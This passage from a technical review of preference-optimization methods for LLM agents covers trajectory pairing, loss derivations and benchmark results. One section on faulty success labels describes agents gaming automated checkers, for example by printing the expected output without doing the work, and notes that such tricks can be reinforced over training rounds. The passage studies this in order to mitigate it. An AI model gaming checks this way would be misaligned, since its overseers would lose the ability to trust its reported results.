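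Self-pairing normally discards tasks on which every attempt fails, but some of these tasks can still produce pairs. *Agent-RLVR* (2025), which trains agents to fix software, gives the agent guidance on such tasks and lets it try again. A guided attempt that passes the tests becomes the winner, and an unguided failure on the same problem becomes the loser. Rao and colleagues do something similar in mathematics. If two attempts both fail, they show the model its mistaken solution and the right answer, and ask for a correction. They then remove the final answer from the correction and check that the model can still derive it from the remaining steps, because a model that has seen the answer may invent steps that lead to it. With Llama-3.1-8B, this method scored 22.2% using two or three generations per problem, while ordinary self-pairing scored 20.7% using sixteen.

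*CoME* (2026) chooses between attempts that all succeed by comparing their reasoning. It samples several lines of reasoning for each action and, if all of them reach the correct action, prefers one with sound intermediate steps to one with unsound steps. This requires a separate score for the reasoning, which an outcome reward doesn't provide.

### LiteCoder-Terminal's recipe

*LiteCoder-Terminal* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that needs little more than a set of automatically scored tasks. Its 602 tasks involve the command line, in areas such as data science, networking and security. Language models wrote each task from scratch, including its files, reference solution and tests.

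The agent, a 4-billion-parameter model that had already gone through SFT on expert trajectories, made two independent attempts in each environment. Peng and colleagues scored each attempt by the share of checks it passed, dropped the environments where the scores tied, and made the higher-scoring attempt the winner. They then trained the agent with DMPO, a variant of the DPO loss for multi-turn tasks.

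Scoring attempts by the share of checks passed can yield more pairs than a binary reward. With two attempts and a binary reward, self-pairing yields a pair with probability $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds. This is at most a half, so no more than about 301 of the 602 environments could be expected to give a pair. An agent with a 20% chance of success in each environment would get about 193. Partial scores let an attempt that passes seven checks out of ten beat one that passes four, even though neither finishes the task. The winner of such a pair is still a failed attempt, and the checks it passed may not be the ones that matter most, since a test that an output file exists counts as much as a test that its contents are right.

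### What makes a useful loser

An agent can learn very little from some failed trajectories. Shi and colleagues noticed that, after SFT, their agents tended to produce trajectories with repeated actions or meaningless words. They compared two sets of training pairs, both with expert trajectories as winners. The "noisy" set used these degenerate trajectories as losers, while the "clean" set used the agents' remaining trajectories.

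The table shows average rewards, multiplied by 100, for Llama-2-7B-Chat trained with DMPO. The first row is the same model after SFT alone.

| Losers | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 63.1 | 56.8 | 56.0 |
| Noisy | 66.6 | 61.9 | 58.4 |
| Clean | 70.1 | 72.4 | 61.7 |

Training on degenerate losing trajectories still improved on SFT, but training on clean ones improved on it by at least twice as much. With the ordinary DPO loss, replacing noisy losing trajectories with clean ones also raised scores, from 64.1 to 69.8 on WebShop and from 60.1 to 68.5 on seen ScienceWorld tasks, although the clean figures come from ETO, which can run for more than one round. With noisy losing trajectories, switching from DPO to DMPO gained only 2.5 points on WebShop and 1.8 on seen ScienceWorld tasks, so the choice of losing trajectories seems to have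 mattered more than the choice of loss. The noisy and clean settings probably also differ in the number of pairs, so quality may not account for all of the improvement.

A degenerate loser teaches the model little. If an agent presses the same button ten times, training on that pair discourages the repetition but doesn't help the model choose the right product or colour. Length makes this worse, because every repeated action adds another term to the loser's log-ratio. Shi and colleagues divided pairs with noisy losers into three equal-sized groups by the loser's length, and trained Mistral-7B on each group for ScienceWorld. With the DPO loss, performance fell quickly as the losers got longer.

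Chen and Yuille go further and choose the mistake the agent is most likely to make. Their method samples four possible actions from the agent at a point in an expert trajectory. It discards any that the environment's parser can't read or that only reword the expert's action, then keeps the one to which the agent assigns the highest probability. Sampling two to four actions instead of one improved accuracy, but sampling more added little, so one plausible mistake per decision seems to be nearly enough.

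The results in *Mining or Synthesis?* also favor pairing similar winners and losers. Each corrected solution is close in meaning to the failed one it came from, with an average similarity of about 0.95 as measured by a text-comparison model (1 means identical). When Rao and colleagues replaced the matching failures with random ones, accuracy fell from 22.2% to 19.8%. If the winner and loser differ only at the mistake, the model can't use anything else to tell them apart.

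Some degenerate losing trajectories may still be worth keeping. An agent that often gets stuck in loops needs to learn to stop, and if a developer removes every loop from the data, no training pair directly penalizes looping. None of these results rules out including a small number of short examples.

### Starting without demonstrations

Because self-pairing needs no expert, an agent might be able to skip SFT and learn entirely from its own attempts. Song and colleagues tried this on WebShop, where the untuned Llama-2-7B-Chat already earned some reward. They let the model explore and paired its attempts by reward.

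| Training without expert trajectories | WebShop average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| ETO | 12.5 |
| RFT | 48.4 |
| RFT, then ETO | 51.2 |

ETO by itself made the agent worse, while RFT made it much better. Most attempts by an agent that averages 17.9 are bad, so many of its pairs will compare a poor purchase with a slightly worse one. The DPO loss falls when the first becomes more probable relative to the second, even if both become less probable. Such pairs also contain no good purchase to learn from. RFT picks out the rare successes and raises their probability directly. Once the agent could shop reasonably well, its failures became informative, and ETO added another 2.8 points.

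That last gain is modest for a single result on 200 test tasks, and the final score of 51.2 is well below the 63.1 that SFT on expert trajectories achieves before any preference training. WebShop was also a favourable benchmark for testing self-pairing. On the ALFWorld test tasks, the untuned model scored 0.0. If it did no better on the training tasks, $p$ would be zero and self-pairing would produce no pairs.

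Chen and Yuille found an even sharper dependence on the starting agent. Their method takes its winners from expert trajectories, so it always had good examples. Yet when they left out the initial SFT, accuracy on StableToolBench was 0% for both models they tried. The models' actions drifted from the required format until the parser rejected them all, leaving no valid but wrong actions to learn from. A competent starting agent must therefore already be able to produce valid actions and sometimes succeed.

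### Useful actions in failed attempts

ETO penalizes the sound actions in a losing trajectory along with the mistakes. In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) use the expert's failures to argue that this wastes much of what failed trajectories contain.

GPT-4 solved only about 35% of the WebShop training tasks. After RFT on those successes, the small agent still failed roughly half of the remaining tasks. On many of these, it bought something unsuitable from the first page of results, whereas GPT-4 went on to the next page or back to the search, and then failed for some other reason. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to find a black wall lamp for under 100 dollars. It opened a table lamp by mistake, noticed the error and correctly returned to the search page. The small agent did not go back when it started from the same mistake.

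Imitating entire failed trajectories doesn't work well, though. On the larger of two WebShop datasets, SFT on all of GPT-4's trajectories gave a 37.2% success rate, compared with 46.4% for SFT on only the successful ones.

Lan and colleagues instead look for the useful stretches of an expert's trajectory. They place the small agent at five evenly spaced points along it and let the agent finish the task from each. If the agent fails from the beginning but succeeds from the first of these points, the expert's actions up to that point probably helped. If it then fails from the second point, the expert probably did something harmful in between, and success from the third suggests that the expert recovered. They train the agent by SFT, computing the loss only on the stretches that helped.

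| Method | WebShop success rate | ScienceWorld success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | 42.0% | 57.5% |
| RFT, 1 attempt per task | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| RFT, 6 attempts per task | 53.6% | 62.5% |
| Exploring Expert Failures | 58.4% | 68.5% |

The fairest comparison is with the six-attempt version of RFT, since the new method also runs six simulations per task in each round. The new method scores 4.8 points higher on WebShop and 6.0 points higher on ScienceWorld. Adding failures by the cheaper GPT-3.5 raised its WebShop result to 62.0%, but used five more simulations per task.

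The evidence for each stretch is weak because it can rest on one attempt from each point. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of success from each of two neighbouring points, so the expert's actions between them didn't change its chance of success. It will still fail from the first and succeed from the second a quarter of the time, and the method will count those actions as helpful. The simulations also require an environment that can start from any chosen state, which a simulator allows but a live website usually doesn't.

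### When the success label is wrong

Every method in this section uses the scores to decide which attempt is better. But the scores can be wrong, because a checker can pass a bad attempt, such as one that prints the expected output without doing the work, or reject a valid attempt that solves the task in an unexpected way.

The effect of a checker's error depends on how the pairs are built. With a binary reward and a successful expert, expert pairing drops any attempt that the checker wrongly passes, because the two rewards tie. This loses some data but does no further damage. If the checker wrongly rejects a valid attempt, that attempt becomes a loser and training makes good behaviour less likely. Self-pairing is vulnerable to both errors. A bad attempt that passes can become a winner, and if the loser is a valid attempt that the checker rejected, the pair is backwards. Repeating the cycle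 can make things worse, since an agent rewarded for a trick will use it more often in the next round's attempts.

False successes concentrate on hard tasks. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that an attempt is really correct and $\epsilon$ the probability that the checker passes an incorrect one. If the checker accepts all correct attempts, the share of false successes among those that pass is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}.$$

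With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the share of recorded successes that are false is 3% when the agent solves the task 60% of the time and 49% when it solves it 5% of the time. On a task the agent can never solve, every recorded success is false. Four attempts would still produce a pair on 19% of such tasks, and the winner in each pair would be a failed trajectory. Extra attempts on hard tasks therefore produce more pairs, but those pairs have the least reliable winners.

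Rao and colleagues measured how often this happens in mathematics, where a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Human experts re-examined solutions that the automatic checker had passed. They found that 28% of the passes were false on problems where two attempts were enough to get both a pass and a fail, 35% where it took three or four attempts, and 49% where it took five to eight. Two language models given the same task found far fewer errors, so a second model is a weak safeguard against a faulty checker. In the hardest group, the better of the two flagged 24% of the passes as false, half the human figure.

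They also replaced a fifth of the training answers with "0", which turns correct solutions into failures and rewards any attempt that answers zero. With 16 attempts per problem, the model found a solution matching the false answer in 28.1% of cases, against 4.3% with two attempts. Yet the two-attempt agent's accuracy fell from 20.0% after the first round to 12.7% after the fourth, while the sixteen-attempt agent's went from 19.5% to 19.1%. Rao and colleagues attribute the collapse to a shortage of pairs. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the corruption reduced the number of pairs by only 12%, and the same two-attempt method did well on clean data. The experiment shows that false labels can ruin training over several rounds, but it does not show that making fewer attempts protects against them.

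Better checkers address the problem at its source. Peng and colleagues instructed the model that wrote their tests to imagine two agents before settling on each check. The check must reject a lazy agent's empty file or made-up answer, and accept the work of an expert who solves the task by a different method from the reference solution. This targets both kinds of error, but imagining these attempts is less reliable than running them.

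Tang also uses labels from tau2-bench, which record whether each action is correct. With these, Tang could take the pairs found by aligning two attempts from the start and drop any whose rejected action was correct or whose successful attempt had already gone wrong before the two diverged. Few real tasks come with labels this detailed. Tang also trained and tested the agent on the same tasks, so the results don't show whether pairs screened this way help on new tasks.

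## Computing the loss over a whole trajectory

The DPO loss needs the probabilities of a preferred and a rejected output under two models. A language model can calculate these directly for a single response. A trajectory also contains text that the agent didn't write, but this is easy to handle. The harder problem is that a trajectory results from several decisions rather than one, and researchers disagree about whether the DPO derivation still holds in that case.

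### The log-ratio of a trajectory

Let $s_j = (u, a_1, o_1, \dots, o_{j-1})$ be the state before the agent's $j$-th action, meaning everything in the record so far. The chance that a rollout produces trajectory $e$ depends on the agent and the environment together:

$$P_\theta(e \mid u) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j)\; \prod_{j=1}^{n-1} P(o_j \mid s_j, a_j).$$

The second product is usually unknown. Nobody can write down the probability that a live website returns a particular page. But DPO only compares the trained model with the reference policy, and the environment responds to an action in the same way whichever model chose it. The environment's factors are therefore identical for both models and divide out, which leaves

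$$\rho_\theta(e) = \log\frac{P_\theta(e \mid u)}{P_{\text{ref}}(e \mid u)} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \sum_{k} \Big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{j,k} \mid s_j, a_{j,<k}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_{j,k} \mid s_j, a_{j,<k})\Big],$$

where $a_{j,k}$ is the $k$-th token of the $j$-th action. The log-ratio of a trajectory is a sum over the tokens that the agent wrote. With winner $e_w$ and loser $e_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(u,e_w,e_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(e_w) - \rho_\theta(e_l)]\big)\Big].$$

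Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) write out this cancellation in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* for agents that solve math problems by running Python code. The cancellation holds even when the environment is random.

The training code has to exclude observations from the loss. It feeds the whole trajectory to the model as one string, and the model assigns a probability to every token, including those in the observations. The observation probabilities are the model's predictions of what the environment will print, and they change during training, so they don't cancel against the reference model's. Xiong and colleagues give every observation token the label −100, which makes the code skip it in the loss. Without this mask, DPO would also train the model to predict the winner's observations and to stop predicting the loser's. A page of search results can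 be much longer than the query that produced it, so observations could easily outweigh the agent's decisions in the loss.

Xiong and colleagues measured how much leaving out the mask lowers accuracy. The scores below are average percent accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH.

| Base model | SFT | DPO without mask | DPO with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1, 7B | 61.8 | 65.3 | 67.6 |
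| CodeGemma-1.1, 7B | 61.9 | 64.0 | 65.8 |
| Mistral, 7B | 60.3 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Gemma-2, 9B | 67.6 | 69.2 | 70.4 |

The mask added 1.2 to 2.4 points, but only 0.4 to 1.2 with KTO, a loss that uses single trajectories labelled good or bad instead of pairs. To explain the gain, Xiong and colleagues point to badly written code, which can produce long and strange error messages. A model trained to predict those messages may get worse at reasoning.

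### A worked loss

Take the desk-lamp purchase again, with the expert's five actions as the winner and the agent's three as the loser. Suppose that partway through training the actions have these log-ratios:

| Action | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| Search | +0.6 | −1.5 |
| Open the lamp's page | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Click white | +1.3 | |
| Click 12-inch | +1.4 | |
| Press Buy | +0.3 | −4.0 |
| **Total** | **+4.0** | **−6.0** |

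The totals differ by 10, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 1.0 and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.313.

The loss depends only on the two trajectories' totals, so it would be the same if the loser's whole −6 had come from its search query. The gradient also treats all the actions within a trajectory alike. At this margin, it pushes up the log-probability of every token in the winner's actions with a coefficient of $0.1 \times \sigma(-1.0) = 0.027$, and pushes down that of every token in the loser's actions with the same coefficient. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026), which derives the same loss, lists this coarse signal as a limitation, especially when two trajectories end similarly but differ in the quality of their steps.

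### Does the normalising constant cancel?

In the single-response derivation, the constant $Z(x)$ cancels because the winner and loser answer the same prompt. Song and colleagues treat the whole trajectory as one response. Their constant $Z(u)$ sums over trajectories but depends only on the instruction, so it also cancels. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* still used this argument in September 2026.

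Shi and colleagues object that an agent chooses one action in each state rather than a whole trajectory at once, and the formula for the best choice has a separate constant $Z(s)$ for each state. After the first turn, the winning and losing trajectories are usually in different states, so their constants differ and subtracting one reward from the other doesn't remove them. On this view, ETO uses a loss designed for single-turn problems in a setting where it doesn't apply.

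Each state has its own constant, but the constants along a trajectory are related, and in a deterministic environment all but the first drop out. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) proved this for a model that writes one token at a time, where each token leads to exactly one next state. The same algebra works for an agent's actions if each action in a given state always produces the same observation.

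Let $V(s)$ be the highest value the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards, counting future reward minus the penalty for departing from the reference policy. This is $\beta \log Z(s)$, once the reward inside $Z(s)$ includes everything that follows the action. The optimal policy is then

$$\pi^*(a_j \mid s_j) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j \mid s_j)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_j + V(s_{j+1}) - V(s_j)}{\beta}\right),$$

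where $r_j$ is the reward at turn $j$, which in ETO is zero until the last turn. Taking logarithms and adding up the turns gives

$$\beta \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log\frac{\pi^*(a_j \mid s_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j \mid s_j)} = r(u,e) - V(s_1).$$

Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. The value after the final action is zero, which leaves only $V(s_1)$. Both trajectories start from the same instruction, so $V(s_1)$ is the same for both and also cancels, even if one trajectory is much longer than the other.

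Some invented values for the lamp purchase show how this works. Suppose the instruction alone has a value of 0.70.

| Action | Winner: value before → after | Change | Loser: value before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.70 → 0.75 | +0.05 | 0.70 → 0.75 | +0.05 |
| Open page | 0.75 → 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.75 → 0.80 | +0.05 |
| Click white | 0.80 → 0.90 | +0.10 | | |
| Click 12-inch | 0.90 → 0.98 | +0.08 | | |
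| Press Buy | 0.98 → reward 1.00 | +0.02 | 0.80 → reward 0.60 | −0.20 |
| **Total** | | **+0.30** | | **−0.10** |

Each change is $\beta$ times that action's log-ratio under the optimal policy. The totals differ by 0.40, exactly the difference between the two rewards. No length correction is needed.

The search query in the losing trajectory also has a positive log-ratio here, so the ideal solution doesn't penalize sound early actions. But one pair constrains only the total log-ratios, and the model would need many overlapping pairs to learn that the mistake was the purchase.

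So for deterministic environments, Song and colleagues' loss has the right form and Shi and colleagues' objection fails. Shi and colleagues cite *From r to Q*, but only as a direction for future work on individual tokens. ETO still departs from the theory in how it labels pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a trajectory with a reward of 1.0 should beat one with 0.6 in about 60% of comparisons. ETO always labels it the winner, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows, and training can push the model past the optimum.

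Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, use the same cancellation for agents that repair software. They add a bonus of weight $\lambda$ for varied behaviour to the usual objective. The total for each trajectory becomes

$$(\beta + \lambda)\sum_j \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j) - \beta \sum_j \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j \mid s_j),$$

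which is the ordinary trajectory loss when $\lambda = 0$. With a positive $\lambda$, the optimal policy gives a larger boost to correct solutions that the reference policy finds unlikely. This keeps the agent's attempts varied, which is useful when a developer samples many repairs and submits the best one. Their proof again requires deterministic observations.

### Random observations

In a random environment, the same action in the same state can lead to different observations. The value of an action is then an average over what might follow, and the intermediate values no longer cancel completely. Xiong and colleagues show what remains. With $\rho^*(e)$ for the log-ratio under the optimal policy,

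$$r(u,e) = \beta\rho^*(e) + V(s_1) + \sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\Big[V(s_{j+1}) - \mathbb{E}_{o_j}\,V(s_{j+1})\Big].$$

The last sum measures luck. Each term is the difference between the value of the state the agent reached and the average value of the states it could have reached by that action. In a deterministic environment, every term is zero. In a random one, a trajectory can win because of a fortunate observation, and the DPO loss attributes the win to the agent's actions. Xiong and colleagues show that, with a probability of at least 90%, the size of the sum is no more than four times the square root of the summed variances of the next state's value. The bias is therefore close to zero when the randomness barely affects the agent's prospects, such as when a simulated customer says "hi" instead of "hello".

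A hypothetical choice between two sellers shows what can go wrong. Seller A always delivers an acceptable lamp, for a reward of 0.6. Seller B delivers a slightly better lamp 60% of the time, for a reward of 0.7, and otherwise delivers nothing, so its average reward is only 0.42. If the reference policy picks each seller half the time and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy picks A 86% of the time.

The single-response formula instead picks B 62% of the time, because it multiplies the probability of each whole trajectory by $e^{r/\beta}$, which gives B's successful deliveries much more weight. But this solution also requires B to deliver in 99.9% of purchases instead of 60%. No policy can achieve that, because a policy sets the probabilities of the agent's actions and can't influence the seller. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) derives the general result: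 treating a trajectory as a single object is exact in deterministic environments, but in random ones it favours risky actions, because one very good possible outcome can dominate the calculation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same explanation.

Masking the observations doesn't solve this problem. If ETO compared purchases from the two sellers, B would win 60% of the pairs because 0.7 beats 0.6, so the loss would favour the worse seller.

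Xiong and colleagues suggest training a second model to estimate the values, then using its estimate of the luck term to adjust the margin in the loss. They leave this for future work and note that it would blur the difference between direct preference methods and ordinary reinforcement learning. Much of DPO's appeal is that it doesn't require training a second model.

How much this matters depends on the task. *GAGPO* (2026) describes the observations in both ALFWorld and WebShop as deterministic, so the trajectory loss is well justified there. Xiong et al. and Yu et al. both treat the output of code as deterministic, which is reasonable for a program running in isolation but less so for one that depends on timing or a network connection. An agent that talks to a person, or to another language model that samples its replies, receives random observations at every turn.

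### DMPO's derivation and its weights

Shi and colleagues' own solution, DMPO, changes the penalty in the objective. Ordinary DPO penalizes differences between the trained and reference policies' choices of action. DMPO penalizes differences in their occupancy measures. An occupancy measure $d^\pi(s,a)$ records how often a policy reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, with later visits discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per turn. The solution looks familiar:

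$$d^{*}(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z$ is now the same for all states, but each turn's reward contains a term $\beta\log Z$. If the winning trajectory has five turns and the losing one has three, summing the rewards leaves two of these terms uncancelled. Shi and colleagues therefore take a weighted average of the rewards in each trajectory instead of a sum, so that each side has one $\beta\log Z$ and the two cancel.

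The next step is to write the occupancy measures in terms of the policy. To reach turn $t$, the agent must have taken all the earlier actions, so the ratio of the two measures at that turn is a product of the policy ratios up to that point. The first action therefore contributes to the term for every turn, while the last contributes to only one. Collecting the contributions gives the DMPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\phi(t,T_w)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)} - \beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\phi(t,T_l)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}\right)\right],$$

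$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

Turn indices start at zero, and $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the numbers of turns in the winner and the loser. Apart from the weight $\phi$, this is the trajectory DPO loss.

In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) dispute this derivation, arguing that DMPO counts the discount twice, once in the occupancy measure and again when it adds up the rewards. They also object that Shi and colleagues introduce the averaging step only to remove $Z$, without showing why preferences between trajectories should follow an average. The objection to averaging is harder to answer than the one about double counting, which is debatable because DMPO's objective also discounts later rewards, and a preference model based on discounted rewards is consistent with that objective.

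Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that no policy may be able to produce the occupancy measure $d^*$. Suppose all the reward comes from pressing Buy. The formula then makes successful purchases more frequent relative to the searches and clicks that lead to them. But each state contains the full history, so an agent can't reach a purchase more often without also taking the earlier steps more often. Shi and colleagues call their loss a good approximation and say that no loss can rigorously optimize the objective in multi-turn dynamic environments in general. The trajectory DPO loss has the stronger justification in deterministic environments, but neither loss is exact in random ones.

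Ma and colleagues agree that $Z$ doesn't cancel in ETO, and say that ETO lacks a proof. To address this, they compare segments with equal numbers of turns, so that both sides contain the same number of $\beta\log Z$ terms. The resulting loss is identical to ETO's when the winner and loser have the same length.

Whatever the merits of the derivation, DMPO's weights have a definite effect. For a trajectory of ten turns they are:

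| $\gamma$ | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=5$ | $t=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| approaching 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

When $\gamma$ is close to 1, $1-\gamma^k$ is approximately $k(1-\gamma)$, so the weight approaches $(T-t)/T$. Later turns therefore count less than earlier ones even as the discounting disappears. The last of ten turns never gets more than a tenth of the first turn's weight, so no choice of $\gamma$ turns DMPO into ETO's loss, which weights all turns equally. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, only the first action counts.

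Giving later actions less weight helps if the later part of a losing trajectory is mostly noise, such as an agent repeatedly pressing the same button, but hurts if the decisive mistake comes late. In the three-action lamp purchase with $\gamma = 0.9$, DMPO would give the search query a weight of 1.00, opening the page 0.63, and the premature purchase, which was the only wrong action, 0.30.

Shi and colleagues' tuning results on WebShop are consistent with this. For both base models they tried, a small $\gamma$ worked best when the losing trajectories were degenerate, and a larger $\gamma$ worked best after they filtered those trajectories out.

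### Unequal lengths

Trajectory length affects training, even though the trajectory DPO loss doesn't need winners and losers of equal length in a deterministic environment. The log-ratio is a sum over action tokens, so a small change per token adds up over a long trajectory. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every action token in the winner by 0.01 and lowered it by 0.01 for every action token in the loser. If each trajectory has 100 action tokens, the gap between the log-ratios is 2 and the loss at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.60. With 1,000 action tokens each, the gap is 20 and the loss is 0.13. The long pair soon produces little gradient, although the probability of each token has barely changed.

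When the losing trajectory is long and the winning one is short, the model can reduce the loss mostly by making the losing trajectory's tokens less likely, without learning much from the winning one. This probably explains why ordinary DPO did so badly with Shi and colleagues' long, repetitive losing trajectories, while DMPO did much better.

The DMPO paper describes its method as a length-normalised version of DPO, but the loss is only partly normalised. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weights in a ten-turn trajectory add up to 5.5, compared with 3 for a five-turn one, so the longer trajectory still counts for more. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the totals are 1.99 and 1.84. A small $\gamma$ makes length nearly irrelevant, but it also removes most of the signal from later turns. The weights also apply to turns rather than tokens, so a turn with long written reasoning still contributes more terms than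 a short click.

Chen and Yuille adjust for token count in their single-action pairs by dividing $\beta$ by the square root of the longer action's length. A pair whose longer action has 100 tokens therefore gets half the coefficient of one whose longer action has 25. A developer could do the same for whole trajectories, but the result would no longer match the derivation.

Ma and colleagues tested unequal lengths on SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which two language models converse and each pursues a private goal. They varied how many turns they took from the losing and winning conversations after the point where the agent had made a mistake. GPT-4o rates how well the agent achieves its goal on a scale from 0 to 10. After SFT alone, the agent scored 7.81 when talking to a copy of itself.

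| Losing turns | Winning turns | Goal score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.77 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.07 |
| 3 | 1 | training collapsed |
| 5 | 3 | training collapsed |
| all that remain | all that remain | 8.19 |

Ma and colleagues take this as support for their theory that unequal lengths leave part of $Z$ in the loss. However, training collapsed only when the losing segment was the longer one. A plausible alternative explanation is that the loss then pushed down more tokens than it pushed up, and the agent lost the ability to hold a conversation. The last row also suggests that equal length isn't strictly necessary, since conversations that ran to their natural end did fairly well without any matching.

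### DMPO compared with DPO and ETO

Shi and colleagues first compared the two losses using degenerate trajectories as the losing examples. Each score below is the average reward multiplied by 100, given as a mean over three random seeds with the reported spread.

| Base model and test set | DPO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, WebShop | 64.1 ± 0.2 | 66.6 ± 0.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, ScienceWorld seen | 60.1 ± 0.4 | 61.9 ± 0.3 |
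| Llama-2-7B-Chat, ScienceWorld unseen | 57.6 ± 0.1 | 58.4 ± 0.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, ALFWorld seen | 47.4 ± 0.4 | 43.3 ± 0.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, ALFWorld unseen | 54.0 ± 0.5 | 55.0 ± 0.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, WebShop | 63.7 ± 0.7 | 64.3 ± 0.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, ScienceWorld seen | 70.0 ± 0.3 | 70.8 ± 1.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, ScienceWorld unseen | 62.9 ± 0.8 | 65.1 ± 0.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, ALFWorld seen | 74.5 ± 0.4 | 74.2 ± 1.2 |
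| Mistral-7B-Instruct, ALFWorld unseen | 88.3 ± 0.4 | 88.8 ± 0.0 |

DMPO is ahead in eight of the ten rows, but many of the leads are very small. On unseen ALFWorld tasks, Mistral's gain of half a point is less than one task out of 134. DMPO's clearest wins are 2.5 points with Llama-2 on WebShop and 2.2 points with Mistral on unseen ScienceWorld tasks. The largest difference in the table is a loss for DMPO on seen ALFWorld tasks, where Llama-2 scored 4.1 points lower, or about six fewer completed tasks out of 140.

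The spreads reflect variation between random seeds but not the uncertainty from small test sets. DMPO also had more room for tuning, since Shi and colleagues searched nine values of $\beta$ and ten of $\gamma$, and ordinary DPO has no $\gamma$. They list no validation set separate from the training and test tasks, so the search may have favoured DMPO slightly.

They then removed the degenerate losers and compared DMPO with ETO, using Llama-2-7B-Chat:

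| Test set | ETO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 69.8 ± 0.3 | 70.1 ± 0.3 |
| ScienceWorld seen | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 72.4 ± 0.5 |
| ScienceWorld unseen | 61.1 ± 0.3 | 61.7 ± 0.2 |

On WebShop the two methods are nearly tied, with average rewards of 0.701 and 0.698 on the original scale. DMPO leads by 3.9 points on seen ScienceWorld tasks but by only 0.6 on unseen ones. This comparison excludes ALFWorld, where DMPO had its worst result with degenerate losing trajectories.

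Ma and colleagues independently compared ETO and DMPO on SOTOPIA, training both on the same conversations. Averaged over goal and relationship ratings with three conversation partners, ETO scored 5.45 and DMPO 5.43, up from 5.16 after SFT. These figures come from a single test run. Both losses improved the agent by nearly the same amount, although neither derivation is exact here because the other speaker's replies are random. Ma and colleagues' own method, which trains on short segments around a mistake, scored 5.63.

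## Keeping good actions likely during training

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the winner's log-ratio and the loser's. In the desk-lamp example, log-ratios of +4 and −6 gave a loss of 0.313 at $\beta = 0.1$. Suppose training had instead moved the winner to −5 and the loser to −25. The margin would be 2.0 and the loss would fall to 0.127, even though the agent would be about 150 times less likely to produce the expert's purchase than before training.

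The winner's log-ratio also has an upper limit, because a probability can't exceed 1. If the reference policy gives the winner a probability of 0.4, its log-ratio can't rise above 0.92, while the loser's can fall without limit. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) maps the loss for such a case and finds it lowest where the loser's probability is close to zero, whatever the winner's probability is.

### Why the winner's probability falls

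During DPO, the average log-probability of the preferred responses can fall even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracks ten randomly chosen preferred responses through four epochs of DPO on a summarisation dataset, all of which became steadily less likely.

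One argument, which *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises, is that the fall is inevitable. Averaged over trajectories that the reference policy itself produces, the log-ratio is a negative KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\rho_\theta(e)\big] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) \le 0.$$

The winners' average log-ratio therefore can't be positive if they look like samples from the reference policy. ETO nearly meets this condition in its first round, because SFT has just trained the reference policy on the expert trajectories that serve as winners. But a drop in the winners' probability isn't inevitable in general. In self-pairing, the winners are the better ones among the agent's own attempts, and training can raise their probability by lowering that of the rest.

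Razin and colleagues trace the fall to similarity between winner and loser. A language model computes the probability of each token from a hidden vector that represents the text so far. When the winner and loser produce similar vectors, an update that pushes the loser down drags the winner down too. Their measure of this similarity, the CHES score, is

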